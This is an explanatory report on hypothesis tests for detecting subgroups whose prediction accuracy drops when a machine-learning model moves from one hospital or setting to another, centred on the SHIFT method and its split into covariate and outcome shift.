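# Testing whether a machine-learning model loses accuracy for some subgroup when it moves to new data

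## How average accuracy can hide a drop in one group

A machine-learning model learns from past records to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within a month of going home. Its developers measure its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, on available records from a particular place and period. Accuracy often falls when someone uses the model in another hospital, another state or a later year, but rarely by the same amount for everyone. Statisticians have therefore begun to build hypothesis tests to find groups for whom a model has become much less accurate, even when its average accuracy has barely changed.

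*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmission correctly for 85% of patients in hospital A and 83% in hospital B. A two-point drop may be too small to worry a clinician, but it can hide a much larger drop in one group. If one patient in ten takes, say, a certain combination of medicines, and accuracy falls from 85% to 65% for those patients but stays at 85% for everyone else, overall accuracy in hospital B is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 65 = 83%. A two-point drop in every group would give the same figure.

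| | Share of patients | Hospital A | Hospital B, even drop | Hospital B, drop in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 10% | 85% | 83% | 65% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| All patients | 100% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

For every thousand patients, the model makes 150 mistakes in hospital A and 170 in hospital B, so its accuracy falls from 85% to 83%. If the drop is confined to one group of 100 patients, that group has all 20 extra mistakes, and its wrong predictions rise from 15 to 35. If accuracy for the other 900 patients also rose by a little over two points, overall accuracy would be back at 85% and would not show the group's drop.

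Source data come from the model's original setting, here hospital A, and target data come from the setting it moves to, here hospital B. The loss measures the error of one prediction. In this example it is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average loss is the error rate. The features, x, are what the records contain about a person, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory values. The conditional loss is the expected loss for people with features x, written Z0(x) in the source and Z1(x) in the target. For patients on the troublesome medicines, Z0(x) is 0.15 and Z1(x) is 0.35; for the rest, both are 0.15. A subgroup is a set of people defined by any rule on their features, including one that no clinician has thought of or named. In formulas, A stands for a subgroup, not hospital A.

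Some real models lose more accuracy for one group than for another. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on surgical cases from 2013 at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, then evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covered about 1.74 million cases. The model for pneumonia after surgery lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but it lost more for Black patients, and the gap grew over the decade. Recalibrating the model on the whole population helped both groups but did not close the gap. The readmission model also got worse overall, but its gaps by race stayed stable, so a drop in average accuracy does not by itself show that one group lost more than another. The study was exploratory and compared only groups already labeled in the records, by race and by sex. It had too few patients who were neither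 Black nor White to analyze them separately.

### The vocabulary of a hypothesis test

If the model is wrong for 7 of 20 patients in the group, it may have become worse for such patients, or the high error rate may be due to chance. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when the data fit too badly with an assumption the analyst wrote down beforehand, called the null hypothesis. Textbooks mostly use "no difference" as the null, but Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that an analyst can equally test the hypothesis that an effect is no greater than a particular amount. This one-sided form suits the hospital. Suppose the analyst will accept a drop in accuracy of up to 5 percentage points, called the tolerance. The group's error rate in hospital A was 15%, so the null hypothesis is that its error rate in hospital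 B is at most 20%.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. If the true error rate is 20%, the highest rate the null hypothesis allows, the probability of 7 or more errors among 20 patients is 0.087. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis, which here means raising an alarm, if the p-value is at or below the significance level. That level is usually 0.05 and must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. A p-value of 0.087 is above 0.05, so the analyst raises no alarm. With 35 errors among 100 patients, the same 35% error rate, the p-value would be about 0.0003.

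Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, or Type I error, by rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The significance level caps how often this happens over many uses of the test; it is not the probability that a particular alarm is false. The rule can also miss a real drop. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a drop beyond the tolerance exists, and it depends on the size of the drop and of the sample. With 20 patients, the test above rejects at 8 or more errors. If the group's true error rate is 35%, that happens only about 40% of the time. With 100 patients, the test rejects at 28 or more errors, and its power at the same error rate is about 94%.

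The smaller test misses a real drop of 20 points more often than not, so a failure to reject does not prove the null hypothesis. A hospital that gets no alarm may have too little data to detect a drop, and therefore cannot conclude that its patients are safe. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that a conventional p-value can only provide evidence against the null hypothesis, never for it. For evidence that no meaningful effect exists, Halsey recommends other tools, including confidence intervals and equivalence tests.

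Rejecting the null hypothesis also requires care. Greenland and colleagues warn that in a large study, a very minor effect can produce a small p-value when the null is "no effect". Testing against a tolerance instead of zero guards against such alarms. Greenland and colleagues also stress that a p-value depends on all the assumptions behind it, including that nobody chose the analysis because of its result. For simplicity, the calculation above treats hospital A's error rate as known exactly. It also assumes that the analyst named the group before looking at hospital B's data, which isn't the case in a search for unknown groups. An analyst who scans hundreds of groups, picks the worst and tests it on the same patients will find an alarming result far more often than 5% of the time. Much of the methodology in this field is designed to prevent this.

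### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An analyst who checks a model after moving it to new data might want to know whether the data have changed, whether average accuracy has fallen, whether the model performs poorly for some group in one dataset, or whether it performs much worse for some group than it did before. The answers can differ for the same model at the same time.

Tests for any change in the data are the oldest of these tools. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of records could come from the same distribution. Their null hypothesis was that the features in the target follow the same distribution as the features in the source. On image data, the best method ran the images through an already trained classifier and compared its outputs. Tests like these need no outcomes from the new setting, so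 they are useful when outcomes arrive months late or never. But as Rabanser and colleagues noted, a change in the data may be harmless. Hospital B, for example, may treat older patients for whom the model works just as well. Outcomes may also change while the kinds of patients stay the same, and a test on features alone will miss that change.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues observe that teams commonly track shifts in the data because labels are missing or late, but that a detected shift does not show how it affects the model. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which deals with large pretrained models for tabular data, reports experiments on income and diabetes-readmission data in which the distribution changed without reducing accuracy.

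*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) is the reference point for detecting a fall in average accuracy. Its null hypothesis is that average loss in the target exceeds average loss in the source by no more than a tolerance. The analyst computes an upper confidence bound on the source loss once, then updates a lower confidence bound on the target loss as true outcomes come in. The analyst raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone checks the results.

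Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have since adapted the approach to settings with few true outcomes. They use a second model to fill in the missing labels and the small set of true ones to correct its bias. The method still tests an average over all patients. With a tolerance of 5 points, hospital B's drop of 2 points falls within the null hypothesis, so the test is correct not to raise an alarm. Lowering the tolerance to 1 point would eventually produce an alarm, but it would not identify which patients to worry about.

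Slice discovery methods look within a single dataset for slices, or sets of examples that share some characteristic, where a model has high error, without labels that point to them. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) searches a neural network's internal representation for a compact region of at least a minimum size where average loss is high. In product reviews, it found Spanish texts that a model trained on English had consistently classified as negative. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays that relied on the chest drains doctors insert as treatment, and so often failed on patients without a drain. Domino groups images using a model that links pictures to text, and can then describe each group in words. It found 36% of the slices in a benchmark of 1,235 test settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier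 methods. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses both methods as baselines.

High error in a group differs from a drop in accuracy. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the traditional definition of an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds that of the whole dataset by more than a set threshold. In hospital B, a search for such slices could well find the people on the troublesome medicines, who have 35% errors against 17% overall. But it would also flag them if their error rate had already been 35% in hospital A, in which case the move changed nothing for them. The search can also miss a real drop. If a group's error rate rises from 5% to 17%, the group has lost 12 points of accuracy, but the search won't flag it because its error rate is no higher than hospital B's average.

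This report covers the remaining question of whether a model does much worse on some group in the target data than it did on the same group in the source data. The group is not specified in advance. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that slice discovery could in principle be extended to look for such drops, but most existing methods only estimate how badly a model does on a group, with no test or confidence interval to separate a real drop from a chance one.

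They presented their own method, SHIFT (Subgroup-scanning Hierarchical Inference Framework for performance drifT), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Harvineet Singh, Fan Xia, Andrew Chuang, Julian Hong and Jean Feng work at the University of California, San Francisco, and their coauthor Alexej Gossmann is an independent researcher. The method has two stages, labeled "Where?" and "How?". The first tests whether accuracy has dropped unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, with one test for drops due to a change in who appears in the data and another for drops due to a change in the outcomes of people with the same features. If a test detects a drop, the second stage checks whether a change in just a few variables can explain it. They chose yes-or-no tests over identifying everyone affected because such tests need less data, and hospitals often have little.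 A team that knows which patients the model has become less accurate for, and which variables explain the drop, can correct the model for those patients without changing it for everyone else.

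## What counts as a group losing accuracy

Before testing, an analyst has to choose two limits, which depend on the setting. The tolerance, written τ (tau), is the largest acceptable drop in a group's accuracy. The minimum group size, written ε (epsilon), is the smallest share of the population a group can make up and still count. Suppose the hospital keeps its tolerance of 5 percentage points and sets a minimum size of 5% of patients.

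The null hypothesis is that, for every subgroup A that holds at least a share ε of the source population and at least a share ε of the target population,

E1[loss | X in A] − E0[loss | X in A] ≤ τ.

E0 and E1 are averages over the source and the target, X is a person's features, and the bar restricts the average to people in A. With the 0-or-1 loss used so far, the left-hand side is the group's drop in accuracy. Singh and colleagues define the allowed groups the same way, except that a group's shares must exceed ε rather than just reach it. They also split the left-hand side into one part for each of SHIFT's two first-stage tests and compare each part with τ.

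The hypothesis covers every subgroup that a rule on the features can pick out, so it is false if any one of them loses more than 5 points of accuracy. Checking one feature at a time can miss such a group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that gives a positive decision only to Black men and white women. Men, women, Black people and white people all get positive decisions half the time, but Black women never do.

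The whole population also counts as a group. If accuracy fell by 6 points in every group of patients, the null hypothesis would be false even though no group lost more than any other. Rejecting it is therefore evidence that some group lost more accuracy than the tolerance, but not that some groups lost more than others.

A group must be defined by features alone. Without that limit, as Kearns and colleagues point out, anyone could call an imperfect classifier unfair to the people it misclassified. The patients misclassified in hospital B have an error rate of 100%, but nobody could have picked them out in advance.

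The limit also makes the result depend on what the records contain. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus (2022) studies policies that help on average but may harm some people. He proves that the worst-affected share of all people fares at least as badly as the worst-affected share that recorded features can define. Averaging over recorded groups can hide a drop in accuracy in the same way. In the earlier example, the tenth of patients on a certain combination of medicines lost 20 points. If the records left out medicines, and the use of those medicines was unrelated to every recorded feature, every group the analyst could define would lose 2 points, and the null hypothesis would be true.

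The size condition applies to both populations because measuring a drop in accuracy requires a baseline. If hospital A treated almost nobody on these medicines, the analyst would have very few records to estimate the model's earlier error rate for such patients.

### Turning the hypothesis into a single number

The hypothesis is easiest to analyze when outcomes change but the distribution of features stays the same. Each group then makes up the same share of the source and target data, so the condition on its source size is redundant. Let D(x) = Z1(x) − Z0(x) be the rise in expected loss for people with features x. A group's drop in accuracy is the average of D(X) over its members.

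Let h(x) be 1 for people in group A and 0 for everyone else. Subtract the tolerance from each person's rise, multiply by h, and average over the whole target population:

E1[(D(X) − τ) × h(X)] = (share of A) × (average drop in A − τ).

Since the share of A is positive, the result is above zero exactly when the group's average drop exceeds the tolerance. Singh and colleagues call the largest value over all allowed groups the maximum expected exceedance. The null hypothesis is that this maximum is zero or less. For the patients on the troublesome medicines, the expected exceedance is 0.10 × (20 − 5) = 1.5 points, so the null hypothesis is false.

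This form makes it easier to find a suspect group. Each person adds to the total separately, so the group with the largest total consists of everyone whose rise exceeds τ. If those people make up less than the minimum share, the best allowed group also includes the people with the next-largest rises, until it is big enough.

The group with the largest exceedance is not always the one with the largest average drop. Suppose 5% of patients lose 40 points, another 10% lose 10 points and the rest lose nothing. The first 5% have the largest average drop, and their exceedance is 0.05 × (40 − 5) = 1.75 points. Adding the other 10% lowers the average drop to 20 points but raises the exceedance to 0.15 × (20 − 5) = 2.25 points. Either group alone shows that the null hypothesis is false.

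### The worst-off share of patients

The hypothesis covers infinitely many groups, but when the features are unchanged, it is equivalent to a statement about only one, the 5% of patients with the largest rises in loss. Any other group of exactly 5% replaces some of these patients with others whose rises are no larger, so its average rise cannot be higher. Adding patients to the group with the largest rises cannot raise its average either, for the same reason.

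The null hypothesis is thus equivalent to the claim that the worst-off 5% of the target population lose at most 5 points on average. The argument requires features fine enough to separate exactly 5% of patients from the rest. Continuous measurements, such as laboratory values, allow this. In the medicines example, the worst-off 5% all belong to the affected tenth and lose 20 points. Investors use the same kind of average, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure how much a portfolio loses in its worst few percent of cases.

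In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) estimate a closely related quantity, the model's highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of a single population. The analyst chooses which attributes, including continuous ones, define the subpopulations. In one of their examples, a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. They prove that the highest average loss equals the average loss over the worst-off share, and they give a debiased estimator with confidence intervals.

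Their quantity is the level of loss in one population, whereas the null hypothesis here is about a rise in loss between two. Estimating the level in each hospital and subtracting would not give the rise. Suppose heart failure and kidney disease each affect a separate tenth of patients. In hospital A, the model is wrong for 35% of patients with heart failure and 15% of everyone else. In hospital B, it is wrong for 35% of patients with kidney disease and 15% of everyone else. The worst-off tenth has a 35% error rate in both hospitals, so the difference is zero, even though the error rate for patients with kidney disease is 20 points higher in hospital B. Kallus makes the same objection to comparing the lowest tenth of outcomes with and without a policy, since the two tenths may contain different people.

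Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a difference, the worst average effect of a treatment over all subpopulations that make up at least a given share of the population. If the treatment is the move to hospital B and the outcome is the model's loss, this is the average drop in performance among the worst-off share. They apply their method to the effect of Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, on doctor visits. In 2009 survey data, the estimated effect for Hispanic citizens had opposite signs for people with and without a professional degree.

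### When the affected group is smaller than the minimum

A large loss in a group below the minimum size can still make the null hypothesis false. Suppose the minimum size is 5%, and 4% of patients lose 50 points while nobody else's accuracy changes. The null hypothesis covers every group of at least 5%, including one made up of the 4% and another 1% of patients. This larger group loses (4 × 50 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 40 points on average, which is more than the tolerance of 5, so the null hypothesis is false.

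In an appendix, Singh and colleagues remark that if the group whose performance changes holds less than ε of the population, the null hypothesis is true and the group is no longer of interest. As the padding example shows, this is not always so. If a group with share p loses d points and nobody else changes, the worst-off share ε loses p × d / ε points on average. The null hypothesis is true only if that figure is at most τ, or equivalently if

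p × d ≤ τ × ε.

Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the minimum group size is 5% of patients. A group with 4% of patients can be padded with another 1% to reach the minimum. If other patients' accuracy doesn't change, the 4% group can lose up to 6.25 points before the null hypothesis becomes false. A group that loses 50 points must hold no more than 0.5% of patients for the null hypothesis to remain true. If the tolerance is zero, any drop makes the null hypothesis false unless other patients' accuracy improves. Such an improvement can offset a small drop, but not a 50-point drop in a 4% group. Even if the model went from always wrong to always right for the added 1%, the padded group would still lose 20 points.

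The remark can also hold because the features are too coarse. If the records show only whether a patient belongs to the affected 4%, no rule can define a group made up of that 4% and just 1% of the others. The only possible groups are the 4%, which is too small, the other 96%, which loses no accuracy, and the whole population, which loses 2 points. The null hypothesis is therefore true.

Li and colleagues avoid this dependence by letting a subpopulation include only some of the people who share the same features. Applied to the rise in loss, their definition allows a group made up of all the affected patients and one in 96 of the others, so the worst-off 5% again lose 40 points.

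Ties like these also affect the calculation of conditional value-at-risk. The usual shortcut averages over everyone at or above the cutoff for the worst 5%. Here the cutoff is a rise of zero, which 96% of patients share, so the shortcut averages over the whole population and gives 2 points. Averaging only over people strictly above the cutoff gives 50. Kallus explains that when there are ties, conditional value-at-risk lies between two such averages, and here it is 40.

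When a group has a severe drop in accuracy, its average drop can stay large even after many less affected patients are added to it. The group in the example could grow to 40% of all patients before its average drop fell to 5 points, so the null hypothesis is false for any minimum size below 40%. Li and colleagues propose reporting a threshold of this kind, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst average loss is still acceptable, as a certificate of robustness. A model with a smaller threshold is more robust.

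Whether padding is a defect depends on why the analyst set a minimum size. An analyst who wants to catch serious harm may want a 50-point drop for 4% of patients to make the null hypothesis false. But if the hospital has decided not to act on groups below 5%, the average definition does not fit that decision, because a large drop in a smaller group can still make the null hypothesis false.

### Counting people instead of averaging their losses

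A pointwise definition gives the minimum size a more literal meaning. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) uses one to test calibration, which is whether a model's predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. The null hypothesis is that the predicted probability is off by more than a tolerance for at most a share ε of the population. The equivalent null hypothesis for accuracy is that at most 5% of patients have a rise D(x) of more than 5 points.

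The same drop can count as a group losing accuracy under one of the two definitions but not the other. The table assumes a tolerance of 5 points, a minimum group size of 5%, and features fine enough to define any group.

| Who loses accuracy | Average drop in the worst-off 5% | Null hypothesis, average definition | Share of patients losing more than 5 points | Null hypothesis, pointwise definition |
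|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 2 points | 2 points | True | 0% | True |
| 10% lose 20 points | 20 points | False | 10% | False |
| 4% lose 50 points | 40 points | False | 4% | True |
| 0.4% lose 50 points | 4 points | True | 0.4% | True |

If more than 5% of patients each have a rise in loss above 5 points, those patients form an allowed group with an average drop in accuracy above 5 points. So if the pointwise hypothesis is false, the average hypothesis is false too, but the 4% group shows that the reverse does not hold. The pointwise definition does not depend on how far anyone's loss rises beyond the tolerance, so the 4% group would satisfy it even if the model had gone from always right to always wrong for those patients.

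Singh and colleagues' remark about small groups is correct under the pointwise definition. The two definitions also agree when there is no minimum size (ε = 0), the case Feng and colleagues concentrate on. Each hypothesis is then true only if the set of people whose rise exceeds the tolerance has probability zero.

### Dividing by the size of the group

Singh and colleagues compare their approach with the maximum mean discrepancy, an established measure of how far apart two distributions are. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, across all functions in a chosen class. The class must be rich enough that the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions match, yet restricted enough that analysts can estimate the discrepancy well from a limited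 sample. Gretton and colleagues use a class of smooth functions.

Singh and colleagues use one function for each allowed group, which equals the loss for people in the group and zero for everyone else. Each average includes the whole population, zeros and all, so when the features have not changed, the difference between the two averages is the group's drop multiplied by its share of the population. If accuracy drops 20 points for a tenth of patients, the difference is 0.10 × 20 = 2 points, the same as if it drops 2 points for everyone. The maximum mean discrepancy is 2 points in each of the first three rows of the table, so it cannot distinguish a mild drop for everyone from a severe drop for a few.

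Dividing by the group's share of patients gives the average drop among its members, which is 20 points for the tenth of patients and 2 points when the drop is spread evenly. Singh and colleagues call the largest such difference the maximum conditional-mean discrepancy. It can be large even when only a small group has a large drop, and they connect this to the priority they give fairness.

The maximum expected exceedance also multiplies by the group's share, but it subtracts the tolerance first. A small share makes the exceedance smaller without changing its sign, and whether the null hypothesis is true depends only on the sign. Singh and colleagues recommend estimating a version divided by the group's share, because its efficient estimator has lower variance.

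Kearns and colleagues deliberately weight gaps by group size. They compare a group's rate of positive decisions, or of false positives, with the overall rate. For positive decisions, they multiply the gap by the group's share of the population and require the result to stay below the same limit for every group. This allows a large gap in a small enough group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* justifies this on the grounds that nobody can estimate rates reliably in very small groups.

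*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives an extreme case from clustering, which sorts records into groups of similar ones. Suppose an algorithm divides n people evenly between two clusters, and one subgroup contains a single person. That subgroup's split is 100% to 0%, while the overall split is 50% to 50%. The absolute difference is 0.5 for each cluster, so the total is 1 however good the clustering is. Multiplying the total by the subgroup's share of the population, 1/n, reduces it to 1/n.

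A measure that divides by group size needs some other protection against tiny groups, which here is the minimum size. For groups above the minimum, only the average drop matters. For smaller groups, if nobody else's accuracy changes and the features are fine enough for padding, the condition p × d ≤ τ × ε limits the drop times the group's share, as Kearns and colleagues do for groups of every size.

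## Changed populations and changed outcomes

SHIFT's two first-stage tests correspond to two ways a model can lose accuracy for a group. Under covariate shift, the group includes a larger share of people for whom the model was already less accurate. Under outcome shift, people with the same features have different outcomes than before.

Suppose the group is patients with heart failure, and at each hospital the model's error rate within the group depends only on age. In hospital A, 20% of the group are 75 or older. The model is wrong for 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones, so the group's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. In hospital B, 60% of the group are 75 or older. The model is wrong for 40% of the older patients and still 10% of the younger ones, so the group's error rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%, and accuracy is 14 percentage points lower than in hospital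 A.

With hospital B's mix of patients and hospital A's error rates, the group's error rate would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. Going from 14% to 22% changes only the mix of patients, so covariate shift accounts for 8 of the 14 points. Going from 22% to 28% changes only the error rates, so outcome shift accounts for the other 6.

The same steps work for any subgroup A. Its average loss is E0[Z0 | A] in the source and E1[Z1 | A] in the target, where "| A" is short for "| X in A". Adding and subtracting E1[Z0 | A], the loss that the target's members would have had in the source, gives

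E1[loss | A] − E0[loss | A] = E1[Z1 − Z0 | A] + (E1[Z0 | A] − E0[Z0 | A]).

The outcome part is E1[Z1 − Z0 | A], and the covariate part is E1[Z0 | A] − E0[Z0 | A]. The covariate part uses only source error rates, so it can be large even if the model is as accurate as before for every kind of patient. The covariate part is zero in any group whose members all had the same error rate in the source. For example, among the older heart-failure patients alone, the covariate part is zero and the outcome part is 10 points.

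Singh and colleagues turn each part into a null hypothesis. Both cover every allowed subgroup A:

- **Covariate hypothesis:** E1[Z0 | A] − E0[Z0 | A] ≤ τ.
- **Outcome hypothesis:** E1[Z1 − Z0 | A] ≤ τ.

The group that violates the covariate hypothesis may be quite different from the group that violates the outcome hypothesis. An analyst could miss this by first finding one badly affected group and then splitting its accuracy drop into a covariate part and an outcome part.

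### Why the cause matters for repair

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, an earlier paper by Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), describes the usual repairs. If the covariate part is large and the outcome part is small, a team can retrain the model on the original data, reweighted to resemble the new population. This can work because Hospital A's records still show how features relate to outcomes, even though they include too few older patients. If outcomes have changed, those records are out of date, and the standard advice is to collect data from the new setting to recalibrate or fine-tune the model. If two hospitals document a diagnosis differently, it may be better to fix the documentation and leave the model unchanged.

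The split between covariate shift and outcome shift depends on which features the records contain. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used census data from West Virginia to train a model that predicts whether a person has a job, and deliberately left out education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Their method attributed about 6.3 points of the drop to outcome shift and 2.1 to covariate shift. Because the model's features did not include education, the difference in education between the states showed up as a change in outcomes among people with the same features. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, it reached 70% accuracy in Maryland. A large drop attributed to outcome shift can therefore mean that a feature is missing,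 and adding it may cost less than collecting enough new data to train another model.

The split also does not identify what caused the change. A single cause can produce both covariate shift and outcome shift. Suppose a disease rises from 10% to 30% of patients, while a symptom continues to affect 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. The share of patients with the symptom rises from 26% to 38%, which is covariate shift, and the share of those patients who have the disease rises from 31% to 63%, which is outcome shift. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two processes that produce the same change in performance from different causes, and concludes that attributing the change correctly requires knowledge of how the data were generated.

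### The order of the two steps

SHIFT changes the mix of patients first and the error rates second, but the arithmetic works just as well the other way around. For the heart-failure patients, the four possible combinations are:

| | Hospital A's error rates | Hospital B's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's mix of patients | 14% | 16% |
| Hospital B's mix of patients | 22% | 28% |

Changing the mix first gives a covariate part of 8 points and an outcome part of 6. Changing the error rates first gives a covariate part of 12 points and an outcome part of 2. The group's outcome part therefore exceeds a tolerance of 5 points only when the mix is changed first. Each part differs by 4 points between the two orders because older patients became both more numerous and harder to predict, and the extra error from that combination is counted in whichever step comes second.

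SHIFT's order has the advantage that the outcome part is an average over the patients hospital B treats now, whereas in the reverse order it is an average over the patients hospital A treated in the past.

The outcome hypothesis covers every allowed group, so whether it is true depends less on the order than any one group's figures do. Older heart-failure patients lose 10 points in either order. The outcome hypothesis is false in both orders whenever the people whose expected loss rises by more than the tolerance make up a large enough group in both hospitals.

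The covariate hypothesis is more sensitive to the order and can be true in one order but false in the other. Suppose the model was wrong for 15% of every kind of patient in hospital A. The covariate part is then zero for every group in SHIFT's order. But if the model is wrong for 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones in hospital B, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, the reverse order gives a covariate part of 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points.

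Economists have long known that the order matters in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits wage gaps between groups in the same way. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, examined how often the order changes the conclusion. They split the difference in death rates between men and women in 139 subsets of a dataset on intensive-care patients. Reversing the order changed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular data. Only 2 and 19 of these sign changes, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level, so many could be noise.

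Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to this gap in one order and reduced it by 0.7 points in the other, although the second estimate was not significantly different from zero.

*Why did the Model Fail?* averages over all possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value. Quintero and colleagues object that an average hides the disagreement when the two orders give opposite signs, and they recommend always reporting both results. Their study concerns deaths, not prediction errors, but the arithmetic is the same. Before choosing a repair, a team could calculate both splits for the group that a test has found.

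### When the parts cancel or add up

The covariate and outcome parts can have opposite signs. Suppose the share of older patients in a group falls from 70% to 20%, while the model's error rate rises from 30% to 40% for older patients and from 10% to 20% for younger ones. The group's overall error rate is 24% in both the source (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10) and the target (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20). The change in age mix lowers it by 10 points (the covariate part), and the higher error rates within each age group raise it by 10 points (the outcome part). The outcome hypothesis is false, so the test can raise an alarm even though the group's accuracy has not fallen.

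Such an alarm can still be useful, because in this example the model has become less accurate for both older and younger patients, and the group's average does not show this. If each age group is above the minimum size, each also violates the original hypothesis about total drops in accuracy. But if the whole group is small, both age groups may fall below the minimum. An alarm from the outcome test then shows that outcomes have changed for the worse, but not that any allowed group has lost accuracy overall. The covariate test can also raise an alarm without an overall loss of accuracy, since a hospital may take on harder patients while the model improves for each kind of patient. To find out whether the detected group has lost accuracy, an analyst must also compare its total error rate in the two settings.

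The two parts can each be within tolerance and still add up to an unacceptable drop. Each hypothesis allows a rise of up to τ, so both can be true while a group loses as much as 2τ. For example, if the tolerance is 5 points and both parts are +4, the group has lost 8 points of accuracy, but neither test should raise an alarm unless another group violates one of the hypotheses.

An analyst who cares about total drops of more than 5 points could set the tolerance of each test to 2.5 points. Any group that lost more than 5 points would then violate at least one hypothesis. But so would a group with an outcome part of 3 points and no covariate part, even though the analyst accepts a total drop of 3 points.

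### Alarms about features unrelated to errors

A shift in a feature unrelated to the model's errors can make the covariate hypothesis false. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent yes/no features. In both settings, the model is wrong for 30% of people with X2 = 1 and 10% of people with X2 = 0, whatever their value of X1. Half of all people have X2 = 1 in both settings, but the share with X1 = 1 rises from 20% in the source to 80% in the target. The overall error rate stays at 20%, but the error rate in the group defined by the rule "X1 = 0 or X2 = 1" rises from about 21% to about 27%.

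| X1 | X2 | Error rate | Share of source | Share of target | In the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 40% | No |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 10% | 40% | Yes |

The group makes up 90% of people in the source and has an error rate of (0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 30) / 0.9 = 21.1%. In the target, it makes up 60% of people and has an error rate of (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.4 × 30) / 0.6 = 26.7%. The rise of 5.6 points exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, although X2 did not shift and X1 has no effect on errors.

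The rule excludes only people with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, so every group member with X1 = 1 also has X2 = 1 and an error rate of 30%. As X1 = 1 becomes more common, these members make up more of the group, and the share with the low error rate falls from 44% to 17%. Membership depends on both features, so looking only at members creates a link between features that are independent in the whole population. Statisticians call this collider bias.

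The group's error rate rose, but the model is as accurate as before for every kind of person, so there is nothing to repair. Other rules for defining the group can produce a larger rise. Among people whose X1 and X2 are equal, for example, the error rate goes from 14% to 26%. A search for the worst group would find this one, so the problem is more serious when the analyst searches for groups than when the analyst names a few in advance.

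The outcome test does not have this problem. If Z1(x) equals Z0(x) for everyone, the outcome part is zero in every group, no matter how the group is defined.

As a remedy, Singh and colleagues drop features that are uncorrelated with the loss before they run the covariate tests. They choose these features using only the part of the data on which they train their models, so the choice does not depend on the test records. In the example, this removes X1. This leaves only people with X2 = 1, people with X2 = 0 and everyone as groups, and none of their error rates change. On real data, they kept 18 of 34 features for the covariate tests of a model that predicts health insurance coverage and 20 of 27 for those of a readmission model, but they kept all the features for the outcome tests.

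Because the filter checks features one at a time, it can discard features that matter only in combination. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent in the source, and each is 1 for half of all people and 0 for the rest. The model is wrong for 30% of people whose two values differ and 10% of people whose values match. The error rate is then 20% whether X1 is 0 or 1, and the same is true of X2. Neither feature alone is related to the loss, so the filter drops both.

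If the values of X1 and X2 differ for 80% of people in the target, the overall error rate rises from 20% to 26%. This covariate shift is real, and the 6-point rise exceeds the tolerance, but the covariate test cannot detect it without X1 and X2. The outcome test has both features, and the error rates given those features have not changed, so its null hypothesis is true. Neither test should therefore raise an alarm. When the covariate test uses fewer features than the outcome test, the two parts of the accuracy drop need not add up to the total.

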